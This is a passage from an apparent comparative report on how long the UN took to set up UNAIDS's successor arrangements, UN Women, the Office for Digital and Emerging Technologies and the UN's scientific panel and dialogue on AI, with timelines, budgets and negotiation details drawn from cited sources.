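The board then had a working group study the options, and on 26 October 2026 it unanimously rejected the closure (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026). UNAIDS will instead become a smaller "hub" for advocacy, coordination, data and community support, while its cosponsors, now eleven, take over more of the technical work. *UNAIDS Board Rejects 'Sunsetting', Opting Instead For Transformation* (Cullinan, 2026) puts the secretariat's 2026 budget at $85.1 million and its staff at 294, down from 608, with only 19 at the Geneva headquarters. The secretariat is still much larger than the one the board approved in 1995.

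The board asked for a fully costed plan for the change, but Executive Director Winnie Byanyima's term ends in December 2026, so someone else will have to carry it out. The board's vote is also not final. Under the timetable in the United Nations' *UN80 Initiative Progress and Next Steps* (2026), ECOSOC would decide the matter in November, and the specialized agencies among the cosponsors would decide separately on their participation. Closing UNAIDS would therefore require much the same approvals as founding it did.

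## UN Women, 2006 to 2011

UN Women, formally the UN Entity for Gender Equality and the Empowerment of Women, advises governments on laws and policies, coordinates the UN's work for women and runs programmes in individual countries. An official panel proposed in November 2006 that four existing units be merged to form it. Governments took more than three and a half years to agree, and the General Assembly created UN Women on 2 July 2010. It opened six months later, on 1 January 2011.

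### The four units

The Division for the Advancement of Women (DAW), part of the Secretariat, served the Commission on the Status of Women, a group of member states founded in 1946. A 1975 conference in Mexico City led to INSTRAW, a research and training institute in the Dominican Republic, and UNIFEM, a fund for projects in developing countries. The Office of the Special Adviser on Gender Issues (OSAGI), which promoted attention to women across the UN, followed the 1995 conference in Beijing. *The creation of UN Women* (Charlesworth and Chinkin, 2013) describes this growth as ad hoc, with each new institution layered onto older ones.

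All four were small. Donovan (2006), in *Gender Equality Now or Never*, a paper from the office of the UN's special envoy for AIDS in Africa, lists what they had in 2004:

| Unit | Annual budget | Core staff |
|---|---|---|
| UNIFEM | $51 million | 47 |
| DAW and OSAGI together | $13 million | 45 |
| INSTRAW | Under $1 million | 9 |
| Total | About $65 million | 101 |

Their low rank limited what they could do. According to Donovan, UNIFEM asked to become a cosponsor of UNAIDS, but UNDP refused because UNIFEM was not a full agency, and said that UNDP would represent women's issues instead.

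Governments had already failed to agree on a smaller merger. In 1993 the Assembly considered the Secretary-General's proposal to combine INSTRAW and UNIFEM. It returned to the idea in 1996 but took no action, saying it lacked information about the legal, technical and administrative consequences.

### Five papers and two resolutions

In February 2006 Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed a fifteen-member High-level Panel on System-wide Coherence to suggest how UN bodies could work together better. Its report of 9 November 2006 recommended merging UNIFEM, DAW and OSAGI into one body led by an under-secretary-general, one of the UN's most senior ranks. According to Charlesworth and Chinkin, the panel left out INSTRAW because of pressure to keep a UN body in the Caribbean and Central America. The plan was otherwise close to what governments later created, so it counts as the first official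 proposal.

This time governments had enough information. Between August 2007 and January 2010 the Secretariat gave them at least five papers on the subject. The options were to change nothing, set up an autonomous fund or programme, create a new Secretariat department, or form a "composite entity" that would both support policy negotiations and work inside countries. In September 2008 the Assembly asked for more detail, especially on the composite entity, according to the paper written in response (United Nations, 2009).

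On 14 September 2009 the Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on the merger, which by then included INSTRAW. In the draft, the Assembly "strongly supports" combining the four units but only requests another, more comprehensive proposal. Oxfam called the failure to give the new body a mandate "deplorable", according to VOA, the US-funded broadcaster.

Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon issued the comprehensive proposal on 6 January 2010. Two months later, at the annual meeting of the Commission on the Status of Women, activists circulated a spoof newspaper with the headline "New U.N. Women's Rights Agency Created (Not true)". Norway's minister for equality wanted the body running before a summit on development goals that September. Negotiators agreed on the founding text on 30 June, and the Assembly adopted it unanimously on 2 July.

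### Why agreement took so long

Campaigners and scholars agree that much of the delay arose because the merger was part of a larger package of reforms. The panel's report had five main elements: common business practices, closer cooperation between UN agencies, funding, governance and gender equality. Charlesworth and Chinkin write that some states used gender equality as a bargaining chip and insisted on settling the other four first. They suggest that one motive was the feeling in the G77, the main group of developing countries, that development had been neglected while reforms in 2005 had produced new UN institutions for human rights and peacebuilding.

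Charlotte Bunch, who co-directed the campaign for the new body, told VOA that the result was an "ironic situation" in which most governments supported the idea but it made no progress. Colette Tamko of the Women's Environment and Development Organization complained in Global Issues' *U.N. Women's Agency Remains Politically Paralysed* that G77 countries wanted equal progress on funding and governance, though they knew that the women's agency was by far the closest to agreement.

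Both women were campaigning for the body, and the governments they criticised would presumably have described their own position more favourably. Tamko also named Japan and Russia among the states asking for further clarification. Neither belongs to the G77, so that group's bargaining can't explain the whole delay.

Governments eventually adopted the package in a single resolution, which first mentions UN Women in paragraph 49. The first half of the resolution had delayed the new institution for years, yet its contents look modest. According to Charlesworth and Chinkin, it contains requests to coordinate calendars, agendas and offices, train delegates, review how the UN evaluates development work, and fund that work better.

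**Suspicion of donors.** Some governments thought rich countries were forcing the body on poorer ones. Harriet Harman, Britain's minister for women, urged delegates in March 2010 to counter "the false arguments that this is an imposition from the North". Bunch said some states feared an agency that would enter their countries and "tell them what to do". Stephen Lewis, the former special envoy for AIDS in Africa whose office had published Donovan's paper, named Egypt, Pakistan and Sudan. These governments had some reason to see the new body as a change, since DAW and OSAGI had no country offices and UNIFEM had only regional ones in 2004.

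Japan, Germany and the United States, which paid the most towards the UN, asked what the new body would cost, according to Bunch.

States also disagreed about who should run it. The Commission on the Status of Women was the obvious candidate, but many people rejected the idea because they didn't want its political disputes to affect day-to-day operations, according to an update from the GEAR Campaign, the coalition that Bunch helped to lead. Ban proposed that the Commission guide policy and a separate board of 41 states oversee work in countries. The four units weren't all eager to merge either. Lewis said that they "didn't want to be usurped in power and authority".

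Governments almost certainly saved time by avoiding a potentially long argument about standards. The resolution relies on existing UN texts about women's rights and doesn't mention the 1979 convention against discrimination, the main treaty on the subject. This may have been a poor legal foundation, and Charlesworth and Chinkin criticise it, though they acknowledge a possible fear that renegotiating the standards would weaken them.

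### What the campaign achieved

The Gender Equality Architecture Reform (GEAR) campaign began in February 2008 and grew to over 300 women's, human rights and social justice groups. It built on lobbying in 2006, when about 50 women's organizations endorsed a paper asking Annan's panel for a well-funded, independent body with staff in every country, led by an under-secretary-general.

This early lobbying has the strongest claim to credit. Lewis told VOA that gender was not initially on the panel's agenda. Charlesworth and Chinkin, who had no part in the lobbying he describes, write that Annan asked the panel to examine gender because of considerable pressure from the international women's movement. Without that request, governments might have had no official proposal to discuss.

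The campaign's later influence is harder to separate from that of others. Governments chose the composite entity, which both the campaign and the Secretariat had preferred. The campaign also wanted at least $1 billion a year and seats for civil society on the board, but Ban proposed half that amount and no such seats. The day after negotiators agreed on the founding text, the GEAR Campaign (2010) welcomed its paragraphs on civil society participation and continued to ask for the full $1 billion.

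It is also unclear whether the campaign shortened the negotiations. It kept the proposal visible, which must have made it harder to abandon. But if states were withholding agreement on the women's agency to win concessions elsewhere, making the agency more popular may also have increased their leverage. In the United Nations' *Statement by the UN Secretary-General on the Creation of UN Women* (2010), Ban credited the ambassadors of Estonia and Tunisia, who had guided the negotiations, for the final agreement.

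### Six months to open

The resolution set a deadline of 1 January 2011. In September 2010, two to three months after the vote, Ban appointed Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, to lead UN Women. He had been willing to choose a head earlier and didn't need the Assembly's legal permission, according to Tamko, but some governments had signalled that he should wait.

States elected the board in November, four months after the vote. UNAIDS had waited more than nine months just for ECOSOC to settle the membership of its board. Ban's proposal for UN Women had set out the board's size and composition, and governments had largely accepted his design.

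Bachelet also inherited the staff of the four units. UN Women could therefore open without first filling dozens of vacant posts, which UNAIDS had needed to do. The units had been involved in the planning too; *Establishment of a New Composite Entity*, a briefing written before the founding vote, lists all four as members of a working group that was assisting the Secretary-General.

The inherited staff were enough to continue existing work but too few to provide the stronger country presence that campaigners wanted. According to Global Issues' *EU Faults U.N. for Slowdown in Gender Empowerment*, Ban's proposal called for about 760 people to give the new body a basic presence in 80 countries. The existing field staff numbered 196.

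UN Women published a plan for its first 100 days in January 2011. Its first strategic plan was due that June, almost a year after the founding vote.

### Half a billion dollars a year

Ban proposed an annual budget of about $500 million for UN Women, with $125 million for basic staff and offices and $375 million for programmes in countries. This was more than twice the roughly $225 million that the four units had received in 2008, when $6.2 million came from the regular budget and $218.5 million from voluntary contributions.

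The panel had recommended "adequate, stable and predictable funding" from the regular budget, with voluntary contributions on top. Ban proposed that the regular budget cover only support for negotiations and policy, and that voluntary contributions pay for operations. As with UNEP, governments could vote for the body without promising to pay for most of it.

VOA reported in the first half of 2011 that member states had not committed nearly enough extra money to meet the target. Lewis thought funding would decide whether UN Women succeeded. "The money is everything," he said, and he hoped Bachelet's reputation would help her raise it.

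By 2024 UN Women was spending $669 million a year, according to Cullinan (2026) in *Controversy Over Merger Of UN Women And UNFPA Continues*. After inflation, this was still slightly less than Ban had wanted at the start, since $500 million in 2010 was worth roughly $720 million in 2024, judging by US consumer prices.

### Was that slow?

The founding decision was the resolution of 2 July 2010. It established UN Women "by the present resolution", so that date could also be the formal start in legal terms. However, 1 January 2011 is a more useful formal start because the merged body began to operate then. The same date can serve as the working start, since UN Women by then had a head, staff, money and programmes to run. If its main job is taken to have begun only with its own strategic plan, the working start is about five months later.

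| What one counts | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official proposal to the Assembly's statement of support | 9 November 2006 | 14 September 2009 | Two years and ten months |
| Statement of support to founding decision | 14 September 2009 | 2 July 2010 | Just over nine and a half months |
| First official proposal to founding decision | 9 November 2006 | 2 July 2010 | Nearly three years and eight months |
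| Founding decision to working start | 2 July 2010 | 1 January 2011 | One day short of six months |
| First official proposal to working start (lead time) | 9 November 2006 | 1 January 2011 | Just under four years and two months |

Governments spent about seven-eighths of UN Women's lead time reaching agreement. For UNAIDS the share was less than half, because ECOSOC endorsed that programme while important questions about its board and powers were still open. UN Women's founders settled more before the agreement, which helps to explain why they needed only six months after it.

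Bunch and Lewis told VOA that the process had been comparatively fast. Lewis said that finishing in "three, four or five years" would be extraordinary by UN standards, and he doubted that there would be another new agency for 50 years. They may have been generous because they had just won a long campaign. UN Women took about a year and a half longer than UNAIDS, and over three years longer than UNEP, counting UNEP from the Stockholm conference's formal recommendation. Their view looks more reasonable when UN Women is compared with the proposal to merge INSTRAW and UNIFEM, which had produced nothing in the 1990s, or with UNEP counting from Sweden's first request for a conference, five years before UNEP started work.

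### The proposed merger with the Population Fund

As part of UN80, Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed merging UN Women with UNFPA, the UN Population Fund, which works mainly on sexual and reproductive health. Donovan's 2006 paper arguing for a women's agency considered UNFPA in a section headed "Stronger apart".

In April 2026 a UN assessment team called the merger of UNFPA and UN Women "technically sound", but only if it protected both bodies' mandates and funding. The team found fairly little overlap in their work and estimated savings of $32–38 million a year after full integration, or about 1.5 to 1.7 per cent of their combined spending in 2024, according to Cullinan. The merger would also cost money at first, and the *UNFPA-UN Women Merger Cost Benefit Analysis* (2026) treats the creation of UN Women as the closest available guide to that cost.

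Women's organizations led the campaign for the 2010 merger, but in August 2026 over 1,400 feminist organizations and individuals asked Guterres to withdraw the one now proposed. They fear that it would weaken both mandates, disrupt work in countries and put off donors. *Nine member states push back on UN80 proposal* (Usher, 2026) reported that nine countries, including Canada, Brazil and Sweden, had already rejected it in May.

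The boards of both bodies decided in mid-2026 that they didn't have enough information to recommend a merger. In the decisions reproduced by UNFPA (2026), they asked for details of the merger's costs and for alternatives. UN Women's board added that "the protection of mandates cannot be guaranteed".

UN Women's chief of staff presented the alternatives to a merger to its board on 9 September, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *UN-Women Executive Board, Second Regular Session 2026* (2026). The two bodies could plan their country work together, adopt a joint strategy on violence against women, and share data, premises and services. He said a merger could bring greater efficiencies in the long run, while the alternatives offered smaller gains at a lower initial cost.

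Guterres still defends the proposal, but important donors remain unconvinced. On 28 September the British government said it was open to a merger but had seen "insufficient evidence" to justify one, according to UK Parliament's *UN Population Fund and UN Women* (2026).

Joanne Sandler, a former deputy head of UNIFEM, points out in Truthdig's *Is the UN Rolling Back Women's Progress to Pay Its Debts?* that the General Assembly would have to pass a resolution to create the combined body. Under the original timetable, member states were to decide during the Assembly session that opened in September 2026. If they don't decide before Guterres leaves office on 31 December, his successor will inherit the proposal.

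## The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, 2019 to 2025

The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) is a small Secretariat office that coordinates the UN's work on digital technology, including AI, and advises the UN's leaders on it. Like UN Women, it took over existing staff, who had worked for the Secretary-General's technology envoy. The General Assembly approved ODET on 24 December 2024, and it opened on 1 January 2025. Creating it therefore took eight days if counted from the approval, but more than five years if counted from June 2019, when an official panel described much of its work.

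### The technology envoy

In a 2018 strategy on new technologies, Secretary-General António Guterres said he intended to appoint a technology envoy, according to *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), a report by the UN budget experts of ACABQ. The same year he convened a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. In June 2019, the panel suggested tasks for an envoy, such as identifying technological problems that needed more international cooperation, coordinating the digital work of UN bodies and advising the Secretary-General.

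Guterres adopted the idea in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. The United Nations' *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* quotes his plan for an envoy who would advise senior UN officials on technology trends and give governments, companies and others a "first port of call" in the UN system.

The Secretary-General appointed the first envoy in 2021. That envoy left early, and the post had no permanent holder until Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian diplomat, took over in June 2022. Gill knew the subject well from his time as executive director of the 2019 panel.

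By then three years had passed since the panel's report, longer than UNAIDS took to go from a first proposal to starting work. Negotiations between governments don't explain the delay, because the Secretary-General could appoint an envoy himself and donors paid for this one, so he didn't need the Assembly to approve funding. Even without such negotiations, the process can be slow if the Secretary-General takes a long time to choose someone or the person he chooses doesn't stay.

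Meanwhile, in November 2021, the envoy's staff and the UN's economic and social department completed a survey of digital activities at more than 40 UN bodies, which submitted over 500 entries. The results helped the office find gaps it could fill, and showed how many other parts of the UN might see a new digital office as a competitor.

Donors gave the envoy's office $5.27 million between January 2021 and November 2024, or about $1.35 million a year. More than 60 per cent came from two donors, the European Union and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a US charity. At the end of November 2024 the office had eleven positions, two of them vacant. Three of the nine staff were junior professional officers, whose salaries a sponsoring government usually pays, and the other six, including Gill, were core staff.

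### The AI office that governments left out

Another new office besides ODET was under discussion in 2024. Guterres had set up an advisory body on AI in October 2023, and on 25 March 2024 it briefed governments on its ideas, which included a "small, agile" AI office in the Secretariat. The office would lay the groundwork for the advisory body's larger proposals and later support the institutions that came out of them.

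The United States objected. Lynch (2024), in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, described a confidential US paper that American diplomats had given other governments. According to the paper, "any proposals for new processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms are premature". The US government wanted existing agencies to do the work. For example, the Food and Agriculture Organization could study how AI might improve food security, and the World Meteorological Organization could study weather forecasting.

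Some of those agencies also objected, arguing that they already did what Gill was proposing. Diplomats told Lynch about a "turf war" between Gill and bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which hosts an annual forum on AI, and UNESCO, which had written ethical guidelines for it. Konstantinos Komaitis, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, worried about what he saw as an attempt to concentrate the governance of technology in the Secretary-General's office, when experience with the internet suggested that decentralized arrangements worked better.

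Governments were also negotiating the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on digital technology that Guterres had proposed in 2021. A draft dated 1 April 2024 included a request that the Assembly establish an office to coordinate work on digital and emerging technologies. This proposal was separate from the one for the AI office, with a broader subject and a more modest role.

The Compact did not include the AI office. In September, days before governments adopted the text, Ermert reported in *UN enters the game as a global AI governance platform* that the latest published draft left it out. She thought an AI office reporting directly to the Secretary-General probably went too far for some member states. The US paper is good evidence that at least one powerful government opposed the office, but no public record shows who removed the idea or why.

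The broader digital office survived, and AI became one of the subjects it covers. The new office was surely easier to accept because the envoy's office already existed and nobody proposed giving the new one power over the agencies. The Secretariat later assured ACABQ that ODET would focus on "horizontal facilitation and not hierarchical oversight". Governments also kept two of the advisory body's other ideas, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, as separate bodies.

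### Paragraph 72

The General Assembly adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders, as an annex to a longer agreement, the Pact for the Future. In the April draft, governments would have asked the Assembly to establish a digital office, but in paragraph 72 of the final text they only asked the Secretary-General for a proposal.

The United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 10* reproduces the paragraph, which is quite specific about what he had to do:

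- consult member states before submitting the proposal;
- submit it during the Assembly's current session, which ran until September 2025;
- build on the envoy's office and incorporate its "activities and resources";
- give details of the new office's functions, structure, location, resources and staffing, and of how governments would renew its mandate.

This wording postponed the argument about money, because leaders could adopt the Compact without agreeing on any posts. The Secretariat warned in a statement the day before the vote that five paragraphs of the Compact would need additional resources, but the detailed costs came later.

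It also settled in advance that ODET would grow out of the envoy's office. According to the Secretariat, the negotiators understood that the new office would continue the old one's three main functions of advising UN leaders, serving as a contact point for governments and others, and bringing them together to discuss policy. No one had to design an office from nothing, and Gill's team didn't have to compete with another unit for the job.

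### Three months, and no new posts

Guterres submitted his proposal on 8 November 2024, although he could have waited until well into 2025. Submitting it early gave the budget committees a chance to deal with it before the end of the year.

| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly adopts the Compact | 22 September 2024 | |
| Secretary-General submits his proposal | 8 November 2024 | 47 |
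| ACABQ issues its report | 16 December 2024 | 38 |
| Assembly approves the office | 24 December 2024 | 8 |
| Office opens | 1 January 2025 | 8 |

The proposal was for sixteen posts on the regular budget. Six already existed in the envoy's office and were paid for by donations. The other ten would be new, including a director, several policy officers and three people in Geneva, where many of the agencies that work on technology are based. Budget officials assumed that the new posts would be vacant for half of 2025 on average, so the office would have spent much of its first year recruiting even if governments had approved everything.

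ACABQ supported moving the six posts but rejected all ten new ones "at this stage". It wanted a fuller account of how ODET would fit in with the UN's existing coordination groups, including one on AI that ITU and UNESCO had served since 2020. The Secretariat had replied that no existing body had a broad enough mandate to coordinate work on the Compact, but this did not satisfy ACABQ, which also thought the planned growth of the policy section needed more justification. It recommended starting small and reconsidering the office's size in the next budget. It also cut the requests for consultants and travel by a tenth, or $25,000.

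Both positions have some merit. ODET's purpose was to reduce duplication, so it was reasonable to ask whether the office would itself duplicate something. But governments had just given the Secretariat more work in the Compact, and ACABQ was recommending that the same six people do it.

The Fifth Committee took up the proposal in December with little time left. The United Nations' *Fifth Committee Delegates Support Proposed Funding to Implement Pact for Future* records that ACABQ's cuts disappointed the British delegate. The American delegate supported the Pact and the Compact, eight months after his government had called new AI mechanisms premature. He regretted that the proposal had reached the committee so late, but didn't want to defer it. To save time, the delegates agreed to work from an English version of ACABQ's report before the translations were ready. The European Union's representative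 called this an "unfortunate deviation" from normal practice.

The committee followed ACABQ's advice on posts. In resolution 79/258, *Special subjects relating to the proposed programme budget for 2025* (2024), the Assembly approved the office, the transfer of the six posts and $1,543,000 for 2025. The money came from the contingency fund, which the UN keeps for decisions governments take after the main budget proposal.

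| | Envoy's office, late 2024 | Requested for ODET, 2025 | Approved for ODET, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular-budget posts | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| Regular-budget money | None | $2,691,700 | $1,543,000 |
| Voluntary contributions | About $1.35 million a year on average | No amount assumed | No amount set |
| Other positions | 11, including the 6 that moved to the regular budget | No number set | No number set |

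ODET received 57 per cent of the money Guterres had requested and none of the extra staff. Its regular budget for 2025 was only slightly larger than the envoy's average yearly income from donors. The main gain was security, since Gill no longer had to raise money to pay his core staff. The Secretariat couldn't promise that the voluntary funding would also continue, because it planned to ask each donor whether to continue its existing agreement.

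The Assembly also approved less than Guterres requested for the rest of the Pact. He had asked for about $8.5 million in all, and it approved about $4.6 million. The United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.72 Billion Budget for 2025* gives a lower figure of $2.9 million, which leaves out the money for the Compact.

### 24 or 31 December?

UN web pages give different dates for the office's creation. The press release announcing the office, the United Nations' *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025), dates the Assembly's decision to 24 December 2024. The page that tracks paragraph 72 dates the resolution to 31 December. According to ODET's description of itself, the Assembly established the office on 1 January 2025.

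The correct date is 24 December, when the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote at its 55th plenary meeting, according to the United Nations library's record. The UN published the document on 31 December, which is presumably where the other date came from. The office formally started on 1 January, when the transfer of the six posts took effect. Using the later date for the resolution would reduce the time between the founding decision and the formal start from eight days to one.

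### How long it took

ODET's working start can also be dated to 1 January 2025. It had a head, staff and money that day because it had inherited all three, and most of its work continued what the same people had been doing in December.

The first official proposal is harder to identify. The 2019 panel described an envoy, not an office that the Assembly would approve and fund. But the envoy would advise the Secretary-General, work with governments and companies, and coordinate UN bodies, which covers most of what ODET does. June 2019 is therefore the better starting point, though a reader who thinks an envoy and an office are too different could reasonably start from the draft Compact of April 2024.

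| What one counts | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding decision to formal start | 24 December 2024 | 1 January 2025 | Eight days |
| Adoption of the Compact to formal start | 22 September 2024 | 1 January 2025 | Just over three months |
| Draft Compact to working start | 1 April 2024 | 1 January 2025 | Nine months |
| First official proposal to Gill's appointment | June 2019 | June 2022 | Three years |
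| First official proposal to working start (lead time) | June 2019 | 1 January 2025 | Just over five and a half years |

The UN's own history of the office, the United Nations' *Key milestones*, starts earlier still, with the convening of the panel in 2018.

ODET had a longer lead time than UNEP, UNAIDS or UN Women, although it was by far the smallest of the four and needed the least new institutional structure. The comparison is a little unfair, because Gill and his staff were already doing a good part of the job for about half of those years. If their work counts as the start of operations, the lead time falls to three years.

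The eight-day figure is more misleading, because that was enough time to change the office's name and the source of six salaries, but nobody had to recruit staff or wait for them to move to New York. Three months is a more useful figure for a government that wants to turn an existing unit into a permanent office and is content with its current staff. The ten new posts would have taken longer to fill, but the Assembly rejected them.

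### The office in 2026

The United Nations' *About UN ODET* lists five tasks. The office advises senior UN officials on trends in AI, quantum computing and other technologies, promotes digital cooperation, and organizes policy discussions among governments, companies and civil society. It also coordinates the digital work of other UN bodies and helps implement the Compact, partly by tracking what governments and others have done. Only the work on the Compact was really new in 2025.

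Gill continued as head when the office opened, with the new title of Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The office has staff in New York, Geneva and Valencia, Spain. During the 2024 consultations, some delegations wanted it to have a presence in the global South.

ODET is unlikely to have grown much on the regular budget since it opened with six posts. Guterres asked for additional resources for it in the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026*, issued in May 2025, but the final budget made deep cuts across the organization, as IISD reported. ODET can still hire people with voluntary contributions, as the envoy did, but only while donors are willing to pay. Governments can discuss its work again in 2027, when they are due to review the Compact.

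None of the five tasks is to watch for AI incidents, receive reports of them or warn governments. The closest is advising on technology trends, but that advice goes to the UN's own leaders and rests on policy research, which moves at a very different pace from emergency work. If a government called ODET about a dangerous AI system, the office's staff could no doubt pass the message to the right people, but they would have no duty to answer at night, no agreed way to check the report and no mandate to issue an alert. Governments would have to provide all three, and more staff, before the office could house an alert desk.

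## The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI, 2023 to 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of 40 experts who assess AI research for governments. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies and others discuss how to manage AI. In September 2024, world leaders agreed to create both in the Global Digital Compact, which also led to ODET. The General Assembly created them on 26 August 2025. The panel first met just over six months later, and the dialogue held its first full session in July 2026.

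### The advisory body

António Guterres proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020 but didn't set one up until October 2023. The High-level Advisory Body on AI published an interim report that December, which set out principles for new international institutions and called for regular, independent scientific assessments of AI. The body met in Geneva in March 2024 and in Singapore in May, and published its final report on 19 September, less than a year after it was set up.

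That report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel that would publish an annual report, quarterly digests on useful applications, and ad hoc reports on emerging issues, especially new risks. It also recommended a twice-yearly policy dialogue where governments could voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents that had stretched or exceeded their agencies' capacity to respond.

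Leaders adopted the Compact three days later, but the advisory body had been briefing governments on its ideas since March. The leaders agreed to the two institutions only in principle and left the panel's membership and working arrangements to later negotiations.

### Eleven months to settle the terms

The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the talks. They first consulted governments on 17 January 2025, almost four months after the Compact, and issued a first draft on 19 March. By 11 June, delegates had met nine times to discuss successive drafts, according to the calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*.

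The main dispute was over how much influence governments should have on the panel. Tony Oweke negotiated for the developing countries of the G77. According to Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, his side wanted governments to give the panel some guidance on administration and play a larger role in nominating experts. Rich countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Both sides agreed that the panel needed protection from large technology companies.

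The drafts show how the compromise developed:

| Text | Who chooses the experts | Who provides staff | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 and the Assembly elects 40 advisers | ODET, ITU and UNESCO | A summary by the dialogue's co-chairs |
| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20, half elected by states and half appointed by the Secretary-General, appoints 40 | ODET, ITU and UNESCO | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
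| Fourth revision, 17 July | The Secretary-General recommends 40 and the Assembly appoints them | The UN system, from existing resources | A negotiated declaration |
| Resolution, 26 August | As in July, with "due consideration" to states' nominations | The UN system, from existing resources | "Common understandings" reached through consultations |

The May draft also included a "Plenary on AI", a new body of member states that would meet twice a year and comment on the panel's work, according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* by CADE, a civil society project that followed the talks. The next draft, on 4 June, dropped both the plenary and the appointment committee.

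Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reported in mid-June that the G77 and China could not support that draft and wanted arrangements that prioritised helping developing countries write their own AI policies and laws. The group, which campaigns for human rights online, itself called the draft a "clear regression" for the opposite reason, because it gave states more control over appointments and civil society a smaller role.

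Governments also disagreed about whether the talks on AI governance should lead to a negotiated text. In late June, the draft called for a separate resolution on the subject before a review of the Compact in 2027. This was contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, and by July the draft called for a declaration instead. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second dialogue will only consult governments to agree on "common understandings".

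The two ambassadors were too optimistic about the timetable. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) wrote to governments on 4 June that the negotiation was entering its final stage. On 17 July they wrote that it had reached that stage, and put the fourth revision under a "silence procedure", under which it would count as agreed unless a government objected by 1 p.m. the next day. The Assembly adopted the resolution with changes 39 days after that deadline, so presumably at least one government objected.

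### What governments gave up

The G77 gave up the idea of a standing body of governments to advise the panel. In return, the final text requires the Secretary-General to consider states' nominations and limits the panel to two members of the same nationality, a limit the July draft left out. The group's representative said on the day of adoption that the G77 had shown "considerable flexibility", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The European Union, which had given priority to the panel's scientific independence, was pleased with the consensus.

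Neither body covers military AI. Governments also gave up on agreeing detailed rules for the panel. Oweke writes that they adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency" and left the panel's leaders to decide how it would write reports and handle disagreements. This burdened the panel's 40 members, most of whom didn't know the UN, but it probably saved months of negotiation.

The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), changed the advisory body's plan in two ways that matter for anyone who wants a UN alerting office. It doesn't mention sharing information about AI incidents, as the plan did, and it turns the proposed ad hoc reports on new risks into looser "thematic briefs" that the panel can write whenever it considers them necessary.

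### Choosing forty people

Guterres opened a call for candidates on 25 September 2025, thirty days after the resolution, and closed it on 31 October. The posts are unpaid and last three years. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, or about 65 for each place, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. ODET, ITU and UNESCO reviewed the applications, and Guterres sent the Assembly a list of 19 women and 21 men on 4 February 2026. That was 96 days after applications closed, about half the time between the resolution and the panel's first meeting.

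The Assembly voted eight days later. It had adopted the resolution itself without a vote, but this time the United States asked for one. The result was 117 in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The Inquirer reported that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States could have asked for a vote in August, as it did on a different resolution at the same meeting. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, whom Ukraine's representative linked to a state-owned bank.

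American opposition didn't delay the appointments, because the Assembly needed only a majority to approve them. It could still matter later, because the United States is a major source of UN funds and home to many of the companies whose systems the panel assesses.

### Borrowed staff and no budget

The resolution gave the panel no budget of its own. It asked the Secretary-General to support the panel and the dialogue "within existing resources and mandates", and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. The panel therefore avoided a budget round like the one in which ODET had lost its ten new posts, and didn't have to wait for anyone to be hired.

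On 4 February a journalist asked Guterres how the UN could pay for the panel when it might run out of money in July. He said he expected "a lot of possibilities of finding funding" but didn't name any (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*).

Governments had been unwilling to let ODET run the panel's secretariat, Oweke writes, because UN bodies compete for mandates and donations and might try to influence the panel's work. They deleted the names of ODET, ITU and UNESCO from the June draft and later referred instead to a wider group of UN agencies that work on AI. The three organizations still provide the staff, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the head of ODET, coordinates them. They arrange meetings and give other help when the panel asks, but they don't direct its scientific work or approve its findings.

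The lack of money seems to have limited how the panel met more than what it could publish. Its members mostly work online, and their first in-person meeting took place in Madrid in April 2026, after Spain offered to host it. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, told the Assembly in June that the Madrid meeting had been crucial for settling the report's structure and scope. "It's necessary to continue funding such initiatives, please," he added, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

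An unpaid panel with borrowed staff is quick to set up, but its members have other jobs. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. He doubts that governments can fully protect the panel from the industry's influence.

### The first report and the first dialogue

The panel held its first meeting on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. It had only about four months before the dialogue's first session, which the resolution had tied to an ITU conference in Geneva in July. The members divided into seven working groups, and most attended two or three meetings a week.

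The panel's members published a preliminary report on 1 July and plan a fuller one for 2027. Ressa told reporters that they had written the preliminary report in "about a month and a half", according to a United Nations transcript. It covers subjects including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. It describes rapid progress in what AI can do and finds that no known technical method can guarantee that AI systems will follow instructions. Its figures ran only to May, which Ressa said already felt "like a while ago".

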